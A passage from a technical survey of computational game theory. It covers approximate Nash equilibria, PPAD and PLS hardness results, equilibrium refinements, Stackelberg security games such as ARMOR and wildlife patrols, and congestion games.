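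The guarantees are weaker for well-supported equilibria. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) reports that the first polynomial-time guarantee, in 2010, was 2/3, and that long efforts reduced it only to 0.6608 and then 0.6528. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/2 in 2023 with a simpler algorithm based on zero-sum games.

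### Symmetric games and the repair step

Jaillet and Farina also use zero-sum games, to guarantee an error of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.2929, in symmetric games. They look for a single strategy that both players can use. Let u(a, b) be the payoff from playing a against b.

They start with an auxiliary zero-sum game in which an Attacker picks two actions, i and j, and a Defender picks one action, k. The Defender pays the Attacker u(i, k) − u(k, j). Linear programming finds the value v of this game and optimal strategies for both players.

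If x is the Defender's optimal strategy, then u(i, x) − u(x, j) is at most v for every i and j. Averaging over j drawn from x gives u(i, x) − u(x, x) ≤ v. So if both players of the original game use x, each has regret at most v.

Let a and b be the distributions of i and j in the Attacker's optimal strategy. For every k, u(a, k) − u(k, b) is at least v. Averaging over k drawn from b gives u(a, b) ≥ v + u(b, b) ≥ v, and averaging over k drawn from a gives u(a, a) ≥ v + u(a, b) ≥ 2v. Since no payoff exceeds 1, the regret when both players use a is at most 1 − 2v. The regret is therefore at most 1/3 for x when v ≤ 1/3, and for a when v > 1/3.

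To get below 1/3, suppose the target is a slightly smaller ε and v is greater than ε, so that x may miss the target. The regret of a is then less than 1 − 2ε, which is only a little too high. In addition, a earns at least ε against every action, a fact that the argument for 1/3 did not use. The algorithm repairs a by mixing in a small share α of another strategy:

1. List the actions that earn within αε/(1 − α) of the best payoff against a. Call this list B.
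2. Solve the zero-sum game in which both players must choose from B and the row player receives u.
3. If its value is at least 1 − ε, the row player's optimal strategy earns at least 1 − ε against itself. Its regret is therefore at most ε, and the algorithm returns it.
4. Otherwise, the column player has a strategy z against which no action in B earns more than 1 − ε. Replace a with the mixture that plays a with probability 1 − α and z with probability α.

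Let M be the best payoff against a. Against the mixture, an action in B earns at most (1 − α)M + α(1 − ε). An action outside B may earn as much as 1 against z, but it starts far enough below M that the same limit applies. The mixture also does reasonably well against itself. Since z uses only near-best responses to a, it earns almost M against a, and a earns at least ε against z. Together these bounds limit the regret to

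1 − α + α² − 2ε(1 − α).

With an α of about 0.177, this equals ε when ε is about 0.3229, so one repair brings the error below 1/3. The mixture keeps most of a's guaranteed payoff against every action, so the algorithm can repair it again. The error reaches 0.3 after at most thirteen repairs, and further repairs bring it arbitrarily close to 0.2929.

The 0.2929 result for symmetric games does not improve the record for general two-player games. The standard conversion of a general game into a symmetric one makes each player choose a role, and the players take opposite roles at most half the time. An error of ε in the symmetric game can therefore become an error of 4ε or more in the original game. For ε = 0.2929, this exceeds 1, the largest possible error when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

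### Lower bounds for two players

To show that polynomial time cannot reach every fixed error, researchers need an assumption stronger than the hardness of PPAD. *PPAD-ETH* is the conjecture that solving End-of-Line takes time exponential in the length of the two circuits, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that, under this conjecture, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes time n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) for some constant ε, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. If the conjecture is true, the sampling algorithm is therefore close to the best possible. However, the constant in the proof is very small, and nobody knows whether polynomial time is enough for errors between it and 0.30954.

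An argument called birthday repetition shows where the logarithm in the exponent comes from (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015, *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*). In the reduction of the last section, two lawyers each act for one client at a time. Suppose each lawyer has m clients, and each client interacts with only a few of the other lawyer's clients. Two clients chosen at random rarely interact, so a client's bad choice barely lowers the lawyer's payoff, and the reduction works only if the permitted error is tiny. Now let each lawyer choose a block of about √m clients and an action for every client in the block. Two such blocks contain about m pairs of clients, so they probably include a pair that interacts, much as a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. Because interacting pairs now come up often, bad choices lower a lawyer's payoff noticeably.

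The drawback is a larger payoff table. A lawyer has n actions, where n is about 2^√m, ignoring logarithmic factors, so m is about (log n)². If the original game takes 2ᵐ steps to solve, the two-player game takes about 2^((log n)²) steps, which is n^(log n).

A fixed error in the two-player game still allows a small fraction of the clients to play badly. The argument therefore works only with a many-player game that remains hard to solve even when a solution may let a small fraction of the players play badly. Babichenko and colleagues conjectured that finding such a solution is PPAD-hard. They called this the *PCP-for-PPAD* conjecture, after the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs, which gives similar results for NP. Rubinstein's 2016 proof used techniques from that theory but did not depend on the conjecture.

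OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that the proof covers the original, stronger form. In that form, the reduction from End-of-Line is quasilinear, meaning it lengthens the problem by little more than a constant factor. A reduction that squared the length would weaken any exponential lower bound on running time.

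The proof strengthens a result by Golowich (2026) in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*. The result concerns errors that shrink as the game grows, where the factor 1/ε² in the exponent contributes most to the sampling algorithm's running time. Birthday repetition rules out only exponents well below (log n)/ε. Golowich raised this bound almost to (log n)/ε², matching the sampling algorithm for any ε that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The improvement comes from giving one lawyer a few large blocks and the other many small ones. The lawyer with the large blocks may use only a limited selection of action patterns, which keeps the table small. The paper, whose results came from work with GPT-5.6, assumed both PCP-for-PPAD and PPAD-ETH. Now that PCP-for-PPAD has been proved, the result depends only on PPAD-ETH.

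The proof also strengthens results about markets. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of goods. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) showed that if PCP-for-PPAD holds, finding prices and an allocation is PPAD-hard even when each buyer needs only a bundle within some constant fraction of the best. Panageas and colleagues studied the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, in which people spend equal amounts of artificial money on chances of receiving items such as dormitory rooms. They proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if everyone values every item at 0, 1 or one fixed number in between. Their result requires the allowed error to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of people, but if the conjecture holds, the problem is hard even with a constant error.

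### More players

The known guarantees get worse as the number of players grows. A polynomial-time algorithm finds a (1 − 1/k)-approximate equilibrium for any fixed number k of players. A general method extends an algorithm to one more player, turning an error of α into 1/(2 − α). Starting from the error of 1/2 that LegoNE achieved for three players, this gives 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five, or about that. The errors approach 1 as more players are added, and any choice of strategies is a 1-approximate equilibrium.

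Deng and colleagues proved in October 2026 that, if PPAD-ETH holds, then for every fixed ε below 1 there is a number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time. That number must grow as ε approaches 1, because a (1 − 1/n)-approximate equilibrium of an n-player game is easy to find. When ε is 0.9, for instance, games with up to ten players are easy.

The proof starts with a game G whose equilibria are hard to find even when a small error is allowed, and converts it into a game H with more players. Each player of H submits a list of t entries, each naming one action for every player of G. In every round, the next entry in each list is scored by how well its actions would do against the current mix of entries. Lists with low scores lose weight, until a fixed share of the total weight is gone. A player earns 1 if its list never loses weight, and 0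 otherwise.

After enough rounds very little weight is left, so the players' average payoff is close to zero. Suppose the mix of entries does not give an approximate equilibrium of G in any round. Then every round has enough entries scoring clearly below the best that all the lost weight can come from them. A player who submitted the best entry for every round would almost certainly keep its full weight and earn 1, so every player would have a regret of nearly 1. Therefore, if no regret in H exceeds ε, the mix in some round must give an approximate equilibrium of G, and a short calculation finds it. The argument works even if a fixed fraction of the players may have larger regrets. Deng and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to find and simplify the proof.

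In graphical games, where the number of players can grow without making the description too long, finding an approximate equilibrium with a fixed error can be PPAD-hard without any further assumption. When each player has two actions, the threshold for approximate equilibria is exactly 1/2. If everyone tosses a fair coin, each player plays the better action half the time, so no regret exceeds 1/2. Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and Themistoklis Melissourgos proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/2, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than coin tossing unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. For well-supported equilibria, they proved hardness for every ε below 1, even when all payoffs are 0 or 1.

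They also conjectured that an error of 1/2 is achievable in polynomial time for graphical games with any number of actions. Deng and colleagues' games are graphical games with a constant number of players, so the conjecture is false if PPAD-ETH is true. In polymatrix games, by contrast, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error arbitrarily close to 1/2 for any number of players and actions. Achieving some smaller constant error is PPAD-hard in these games too, even if each player has two actions and three neighbours.

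### After the refutation of ETH

PPAD-ETH takes its name from the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proved it false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm takes about

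2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs. Simpler proofs by other researchers soon followed, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes another from late November.

None of this helps solve SAT instances in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is identical to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which covers every input a computer could store.

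The refutation does remove an assumption behind some lower bounds for games. In 2015 Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein assumed ETH to prove that it takes quasi-polynomial time to find an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. Finding the best exact equilibrium is NP-hard whether or not ETH holds. Golowich's paper, which appeared six weeks before the refutation, includes a second lower bound that assumed ETH. This bound is for a related problem in which a referee separately questions two cooperating players.

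The reductions behind these bounds are still valid, so a weaker hypothesis can largely replace ETH. An algorithm that found near-optimal approximate equilibria in time n^((log n)^0.9) could be combined with the reduction of Braverman, Ko and Weinstein to solve 3-SAT with N variables in roughly 2^(N^0.95) steps. For large N this is far faster than the new algorithms, whose exponent is smaller than N by less than a logarithmic factor. If 3-SAT has no algorithm that fast, the lower bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form.

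The bounds of Rubinstein and of Deng and colleagues, and Golowich's bound for equilibria, assume PPAD-ETH instead. As Deng and colleagues point out, the new algorithms do not contradict PPAD-ETH, because its standard formulation already allows for logarithmic savings in the exponent. But the two conjectures are closely connected, because an End-of-Line instance can be rewritten as a 3-SAT puzzle whose variables stand for the bits of the unknown string and the values inside the circuits, and whose size is roughly proportional to that of the circuits. The new algorithms therefore speed up End-of-Line as well, and a 3-SAT algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute PPAD-ETH. The refutation of ETH is a reason to trust PPAD-ETH somewhat less, but it does not affect the PPAD-hardness results.

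## The best equilibrium and the best commitment

An algorithm that finds an equilibrium does not settle which equilibrium the players will use, as when the two firms' programs chose different standards. A shared rule would prevent such mismatches in many games. For example, both programs could look for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. (The rule fails for the two firms, because both pure equilibria have a total of 3. They would need some further convention to break the tie.)

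Such a rule makes the computation harder. For example, an equilibrium with a total payoff of at least 10 may not exist, so looking for one can be NP-hard.

### Hard questions about equilibria

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has more than one Nash equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, found a single reduction that proves this and much more. Even in symmetric two-player games, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is an equilibrium

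- with a total payoff of at least k, even if k is the highest total in the whole table;
- in which every player, or one particular player, earns at least k;
- that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other distribution over outcomes would make one player better off and none worse off;
- in which a player sometimes uses a given action, or never uses it.

Gilboa and Zemel had already proved weaker versions of some of these results. Fast answers to these questions would help an auction designer check whether the rules allow a bad equilibrium as well as a good one. They would also shorten the search through supports by showing which actions can appear in an equilibrium.

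### From a formula to a game

The reduction starts from a SAT puzzle with n variables. The conditions of the puzzle are *clauses*, and the options in them, such as "x is true" or "x is false", are *literals*. Each player can name a literal, a variable or a clause, or play safe. The table gives a player's payoff against each kind of action by the other.

| | Other names a literal | Other names a variable or clause | Other plays safe |
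|---|---|---|---|
| **Name a literal** | 1, or −2 if the literals contradict each other | −2 | −2 |
| **Name a variable** | 2, or 2 − n if the literal is about that variable | −2 | −2 |
| **Name a clause** | 2, or 2 − n if the literal is in that clause | −2 | −2 |
| **Play safe** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both players play safe, they earn nothing, but either would earn −2 by doing anything else. So the game always has this equilibrium.

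If the puzzle has a solution, there is a better equilibrium. Both players name each of the n true literals with probability 1/n, and both earn 1. A player who switched to naming a variable would earn 2 − n with probability 1/n and 2 otherwise, which averages 1. Naming a clause would earn at most 1, since at least one of its literals is true. Playing safe would also earn 1, and naming a false literal would earn less.

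There are no other equilibria. Against an opponent who is not playing safe, a player can get 1 by playing safe, so the other actions must earn at least 1 on average. The two payoffs add up to at most 2, and they reach 2 only when both players name literals that do not contradict each other, so neither player will name a variable or a clause. A player also cannot mix literals with playing safe, because the opponent's only best response would then be to play safe every time.

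The variables and clauses still matter as possible deviations. If a player names a variable's two literals with total probability p, the opponent could earn 2 − np by naming that variable, which is more than 1 when p is below 1/n. So each variable must get a probability of exactly 1/n. The players must also agree on one literal for each variable, since contradictions would lower their payoffs below 1. Their strategies therefore assign a truth value to each variable. If these values violated a clause, neither player would name any of its literals, so naming the clause would earn 2.

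For example, the puzzle with the clauses "x or y" and "not x, or y" gives a game with nine actions per player. Two choices of truth values solve the puzzle, both with y true, so the game has three equilibria, one for each solution plus the safe one. If the players mixed between "x is true" and "y is false", either could switch to the second clause and earn 2.

The best equilibrium thus has a total payoff of 2 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best total would solve SAT. The reduction also shows that counting equilibria is as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT puzzle, because the game always has exactly one more equilibrium than the puzzle has solutions. As Roughgarden points out, hardness results rule out many kinds of convenient structure, such as the convexity and duality that make zero-sum games easy. Mixed-integer programming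 can still find the best equilibrium of many moderate-sized games.

### Refinements

Economists have tried to rule out implausible equilibria by adding requirements, known as *refinements*. The most popular is *trembling-hand perfection*, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975. Suppose two firms can each sign or refuse a contract. Each earns 1 if both sign and nothing otherwise. Both refusing is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by signing alone. But if there is any chance that the other firm will sign by mistake, signing is better.

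An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of strategy profiles in which every player uses every action with positive probability, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to every profile in the sequence. The equilibrium in which both firms sign meets this definition, but the one in which both refuse does not.

All three equilibria of the standards game are perfect. At either pure equilibrium, a firm would lose by switching, so small mistakes by the other firm do not change its best response. At the mixed equilibrium, every action already has positive probability. The two programs therefore cannot use perfection to decide which standard to choose.

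Finding a perfect equilibrium is generally no harder than finding any Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) summarises decades of work showing that finding the usual refinements is in P for two-player zero-sum games, PPAD-complete for two-player games in general and FIXP-complete for games with more players. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) proves that, for game trees with three or more players, finding strategies that almost satisfy the requirements of a refined equilibrium is PPAD-complete, while finding strategies close to an exact refined equilibrium is as hard as approximating an exact fixed point in FIXP.

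Checking whether a given equilibrium is perfect can be harder than finding a perfect one. With two players the check is easy, because an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is dominated, which linear programming can test. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does at least as well against every opposing strategy and better against at least one. Miltersen (2008) proved in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* that with three players the check is NP-hard, even for a pure equilibrium.

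Miltersen's proof uses the *minmax value* of a three-player game, which is the lowest expected payoff that Players 2 and 3 can hold Player 1 to when they randomise independently. Christian Borgs and colleagues had shown that even approximating this value is NP-hard. Miltersen gives every player an extra action, opting out. Player 1 receives a fixed amount r if anyone opts out, and the payoff from the original game otherwise. Players 2 and 3 always receive 0, so everyone opting out is an equilibrium.

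Player 1's choice matters only if Players 2 and 3 both mistakenly fail to opt out. If the minmax value is below r, some pattern of mistakes holds Player 1 below r, so opting out is a best response and the equilibrium is perfect. If the minmax value is above r, Player 1 can do better than opting out against every pattern of mistakes, so the equilibrium is not perfect. A fast test for perfection would therefore show whether the minmax value is above or below r. Miltersen suggests that the difficulty of testing for perfection is arguably a deficiency of the concept. Players can hardly reject an equilibrium for a flaw they have no practical way to detect.

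### Committing first

The two firms could also avoid a mismatch if one of them moved first. If Row publicly commits to standard A, Column's best response is A, and Row gets the outcome it prefers. Games of this kind are called *Stackelberg games*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The player who commits is the *leader*, and the other is the *follower*.

Commitment can do more than select an equilibrium. It can give the leader a payoff that no Nash equilibrium offers, as in this game:

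| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top is better than Bottom for Row whatever Column does, so if the players choose simultaneously, Row plays Top, Column plays Left, and Row earns 2. If Row can commit to Bottom, Column plays Right and Row earns 3. If Row commits to an even mixture, Column expects 1/2 from either action, and Row earns 3.5 if Column plays Right. Row can guarantee almost as much by committing to play Top with probability 0.49, which makes Right strictly better for Column and earns Row 3.49.

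Row must be able to bind itself to its commitment, because once Column has chosen Right, Row would rather play Top for certain and earn 4. If Column expected this, it would go back to Left.

A *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* consists of the leader's best commitment and the follower's best response to it, assuming the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. It gives the leader at least as much as any Nash equilibrium, because the leader could commit to its strategy from the Nash equilibrium it likes best, and the follower's equilibrium strategy would still be a best response.

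Finding the Nash equilibrium that is best for Row is NP-hard, but the best commitment takes only polynomial time. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm described the method in 2006. For each of the follower's actions, a linear program finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make this action a best response. The leader then picks the best of the results. In the example, with p as the probability of Top, there are two programs:

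- For Left to be a best response, p must be at least 1/2. Row earns 1 + p, which is highest at p = 1 and equals 2.
- For Right to be a best response, p must be at most 1/2. Row earns 3 + p, which is highest at p = 1/2 and equals 3.5.

The problem is easier because only the follower's strategy has to be a best response. Row, the leader, can play an even mixture that puts half its probability on Bottom, which would be impossible in a Nash equilibrium. The follower always has a pure best response, so there is only one case to check for each follower action, instead of an exponential number of supports.

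The advantage disappears if the leader does not know the follower's payoffs. Suppose the follower may be one of several types, each with its own payoffs and a known probability. Each type responds separately to the commitment, so with k types and m actions there are mᵏ combinations of responses. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time if the number of types is fixed, but Conitzer and Sandholm proved it NP-hard when the number of types can grow.

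### Scheduling security patrols

Police who patrol an airport are in a leader's position, because an attacker can watch them for weeks before acting. In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use a program called ARMOR to schedule vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From November it also assigned dog teams to terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the program's model, in which the police are the leader and the attacker belongs to one of several types, such as a smuggler or a well-financed terrorist. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack would do and the chance of stopping it. They do not sum to zero, since even a failed attack may bring the attacker publicity.

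The largest dog-team game had 784 actions for the police and 8 for each of four attacker types. The method with one linear program per response has to consider 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of responses. With more than two types, it did not finish within 20 minutes. ARMOR used a mixed-integer program called DOBSS, which has one yes-or-no variable for each action of each attacker type. DOBSS solved the games with all four types within 80 seconds. ARMOR then drew each schedule at random from the optimal probabilities. Officers could override the schedule, but ARMOR warned them if they forced an assignment that should be rare or forbade one that should be common.

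This approach appealed partly because it was tractable. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), in *Security Applications*, contrast the PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibrium with the polynomial-time algorithms for some Stackelberg games. They also describe two successors to ARMOR. The first, IRIS, went into pilot use in October 2009 and assigns US air marshals to flights, a problem with thousands of staff and tens of thousands of flights. The second, GUARDS, is for a range of airport security activities, and the Transportation Security Administration was testing it in Pittsburgh and Los Angeles.

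Games of this size are too large to list every possible deployment. Ten guards can cover 100 targets in more than 10¹³ ways. But if the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether someone is guarding it, 100 coverage probabilities are enough to describe the defence. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give this example, in which two guards can each protect one of four targets:

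| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded / unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded / unguarded | Optimal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 2/3 |

The coverage probabilities add up to 2, the number of guards, and make the attacker's expected payoff 0 at every target. When guards have to follow routes or flight schedules, they cannot achieve some coverage probabilities. Algorithms for such games often start with a few deployments and add another only if it would improve the solution.

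### What the evaluations measured

Most of the favourable figures for ARMOR come from its own model. With the payoffs the police supplied, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six teams that chose terminals uniformly at random. On one Friday, the expected payoffs were 1.37 for the three teams and −1.47 for the six. This comparison shows the value of weighting targets by importance if the model of the attacker is right, but it does not test the model.

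*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports laboratory experiments in which volunteers played attackers trying to get at gold that pirates were defending. The game was designed to resemble an attack on an airport terminal. ARMOR's strategies beat uniform randomisation in every condition, whether the volunteers knew the defender's probabilities exactly or not at all. Strategies designed to exploit typical human mistakes did even better against some players.

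In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Pita and colleagues had already cautioned that arrests did not prove that the schedule was responsible, since there was no controlled experiment. A comparison with earlier years would not prove it either, because a larger budget let the police run several checkpoints at once after ARMOR was introduced. Before then, they had staffed a single checkpoint all day and rotated it in a fixed, repeating order, which an observer could have learned. The most important benefit, attacks that never happened because of the patrols, is almost impossible to measure. Taylor and colleagues note that switching the system off on some days to see what happens would be impractical at best and unethical at worst.

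The strongest practical case for ARMOR is that it compares well with what it replaced. Its weighted random schedules cost little, save staff time, and avoid the predictable patterns that people fall into when they try to be random.

### Doubts about the attacker

The theory assumes that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities, calculates a best response and breaks ties in the defender's favour. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) acknowledges that surveillance would probably not reveal all of a complex strategy, but argues that the assumption is cautious, because a weaker attacker will not do more damage than the model predicts.

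That is true of zero-sum games, where a maximin strategy's guarantee holds against any opponent, but not of games in general. In the example with four targets, the attacker is indifferent between all of them, and the model assumes an attack on target 1, where the defender loses 0.5 on average. An attacker who knew nothing about the patrols might instead attack target 4, the most valuable, where the defender loses 4.67 on average. If the defender always guarded target 4, and guarded target 3 at least a third of the time, the expected loss would be at most 2 whichever target was attacked.

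Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed that, in theory, a leader in almost all games can get arbitrarily close to the optimal payoff even if the follower breaks ties in the worst way for the leader. If the defender lowers the coverage of target 1 from 0.5 to 0.49, attacking target 1 becomes the attacker's only best response, and the defender loses 0.51. However, the attacker gains only 0.02 by choosing target 1 over target 4, so a slight misjudgement would still lead to a large loss for the defender.

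Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that this fragility is typical. In almost all games, the optimal commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable, where unstable means that the follower has another best response that is worse for the leader. If the follower strictly preferred one action, the only binding constraints in the linear program would be that probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the leader's best choice would be a pure strategy. A mixed optimum therefore occurs only where the follower is indifferent between actions. In the two-by-two game, Row's even mixture earns 3.5 if Column plays Right but only 1.5 if Column plays Left. A leader can allow for this by assuming that the follower may choose any response within some margin of the best, but according to Bulinski and colleagues, methods for this do not scale to large games.

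ARMOR's dog-team games seem to have been less fragile. Taylor and colleagues calculated the police's expected payoff with ties broken in their favour, at random and against them, and found little difference. Multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four also barely changed the checkpoint strategies. But Taylor and colleagues warn that errors in the payoffs can in principle change the optimal schedule arbitrarily. In the two-by-two game, for example, if Row mistakenly believes that Column earns 2 instead of 1 from Bottom and Right, Row's best commitment appears to be Top with probability 2/3, for a payoff of about 3.67. Column would actually respond with Left, and Row would earn 1.67.

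Another approach is to replace the perfectly rational attacker with a statistical model. In a *quantal response* model, the attacker chooses better targets more often but not always. In one version that Sinha and colleagues describe, the probability of an attack on target t is proportional to e^(wc + a), where c is the target's coverage, a is its attractiveness and w is a negative number. Both w and a are estimated from data. This model makes the defender's problem nonlinear and much harder to solve. The model can also be wrong, and researchers are still studying how to protect defenders when it is, as in *Beyond Best Response* (2026).

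### Where the systems stand

By 2018, according to Sinha and colleagues, the US Coast Guard was using PROTECT to schedule patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports, and IRIS was still in use. Researchers had tested other systems for fare inspection on the Los Angeles Metro, traffic enforcement in Israel and drug interdiction in Chile and Argentina. Bulinski and colleagues' 2026 list of deployed systems contains mostly the same names, which suggests that the expansion of the first decade has slowed, at least among publicly known systems.

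Wildlife protection moved towards prediction. Poachers are less likely than terrorists to study patrols and calculate a best response, so models of their behaviour have to come from data. Harvard SEAS's *outsmarting poachers* (2019) describes PAWS, an AI system that predicts the risk of poaching in each part of a reserve and helps rangers to plan patrols. Rangers in Uganda and Malaysia had helped to test it.

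Pickles (2026) writes in *Catching needles in haystacks* that patrol-planning methods with measured results in the field "remain rare". The paper reports on one such method, with data from a decade of patrols in 1,200 square kilometres of Malaysian forest. The method ranks routes by how poachers use the terrain and tracks how long ago rangers last patrolled each one. After it was introduced, the share of active incursions that rangers detected rose from 16% to 50%, and their success rate in locating the poachers' camp rose from 20% to 56%, with the same number of teams. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the decade may account for part of the improvement, but it measures results in the forest rather than payoffs in a model.

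## Pure equilibria, potential games and team games

Security patrols have to be random because an attacker can exploit any fixed pattern. In many other situations, such as driving to work, people pick a single action. A *pure equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which every player uses a pure strategy. Finding one doesn't require searching through supports, but not every game has one.

Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is easy when a game is given as a payoff table, but NP-complete for graphical games, even when each player has only a few neighbours. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011) proved in *Pure Nash Equilibria* that the problem is also NP-complete for games whose network has no cycles, if players can have many neighbours and a program computes the payoffs. The problem becomes easy when the neighbourhoods are small and the network is close to a tree. Each player's best-response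 condition then involves only a few players, and an algorithm can combine these conditions one neighbourhood at a time.

### Congestion games

Some classes of games, such as congestion games, always have a pure equilibrium. In a *congestion game*, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives an example in which three drivers travel from S to T through a network with two intermediate points, X and Y. The delays on each road are as follows.

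| Road | One driver | Two drivers | Three drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose Ana drives S–X–Y–T, Ben drives S–X–T and Cleo drives S–Y–T. Cleo's journey takes 9, and she can reduce it to 8 by switching to Ben's route. Ana's journey then takes 7, and she can reduce it to 5 by switching to Cleo's old route. After that, no driver can save time by switching alone.

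| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total delay | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 5 | 9 | 23 | 18 |
| After Cleo's move | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 17 |
| After Ana's move | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 15 |

The last column gives the value of a function that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. For each road, it adds the delay for one driver, the delay for two drivers, and so on up to the number of drivers on the road. At the start, two drivers use the road from S to X, so that road contributes 2 + 3 = 5. Leaving a road removes the last term of its sum, which is the delay the driver had there, and joining a road adds a term equal to the driver's new delay there. So when a driver changes route, the function changes by exactly as much as that driver's travel time. The total delay does not have this property. Cleo's move shortened her trip by 1 and Ana's by 2 but lengthened Ben's by 3, so the total did not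 change.

Every improving move lowers Rosenthal's function, and there are finitely many combinations of routes, so the moves must eventually stop. They can stop only at a pure equilibrium. A game with a function that tracks every player's gains in this way is a *potential game*, and the function is its *potential*. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed that every potential game is essentially a congestion game.

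The argument depends on every driver controlling the same amount of traffic. If some control more than others, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

### Local search and PLS

When all drivers have the same start and destination, as in the example, a fast algorithm can find an equilibrium. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with parallel lanes that hold one driver each. The lanes' delays are the road's delays with one driver, two drivers and so on. A standard algorithm for routing traffic with the lowest total delay in this new network then minimises the potential.

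When players have different starts and destinations, the problem becomes much harder. Improving moves still lead to an equilibrium, but the potential can be enormous even when the delays take little space to write down, and each move may reduce it only slightly. Fabrikant and colleagues showed that some games have a starting point from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

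Another algorithm might find an equilibrium quickly without following these moves, just as one might solve a two-player game without following Lemke–Howson paths. The evidence against this comes from the class *PLS*, short for "polynomial local search". The task in a PLS problem is to find a candidate solution that has no neighbour with a lower value. One fast procedure calculates the value of any candidate, and another finds a neighbour with a lower value or reports that there is none. A solution always exists because the value cannot keep falling forever, whereas PPAD problems have solutions because a path must end.

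Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. The simplest version of their proof starts from a puzzle with true-or-false variables and weighted conditions. Each condition involves three variables and fails if all three have the same value. It is PLS-complete to find an assignment in which changing any one variable would not reduce the total weight of the failed conditions. In the corresponding game, each variable is a player, and each condition has two resources, one for "true" and one for "false". A player who chooses "true" uses the "true" resource of every condition that involves their variable, and likewise for "false". A resource's cost is zero with one or two users and equals the condition's weight with three. The potential is then the total weight of the failed conditions, so the pure equilibria are exactly the assignments that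 the puzzle asks for. The proof for road networks is much longer, because players could take routes that do not correspond to either truth value.

The problem becomes easy if we allow a small fixed error. Suppose there are n players, with costs scaled so that no player's cost exceeds 1. The potential is never more than the players' total cost, so it is at most n. If players move only when they can reduce their cost by more than ε, play stops within n/ε moves, and no player's regret then exceeds ε. But a regret of 0.01 is large for a player whose cost is only 0.011. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* shows that the problem is PLS-complete again if the error is relative, meaning that no player can reduce its cost by more than a given factor.

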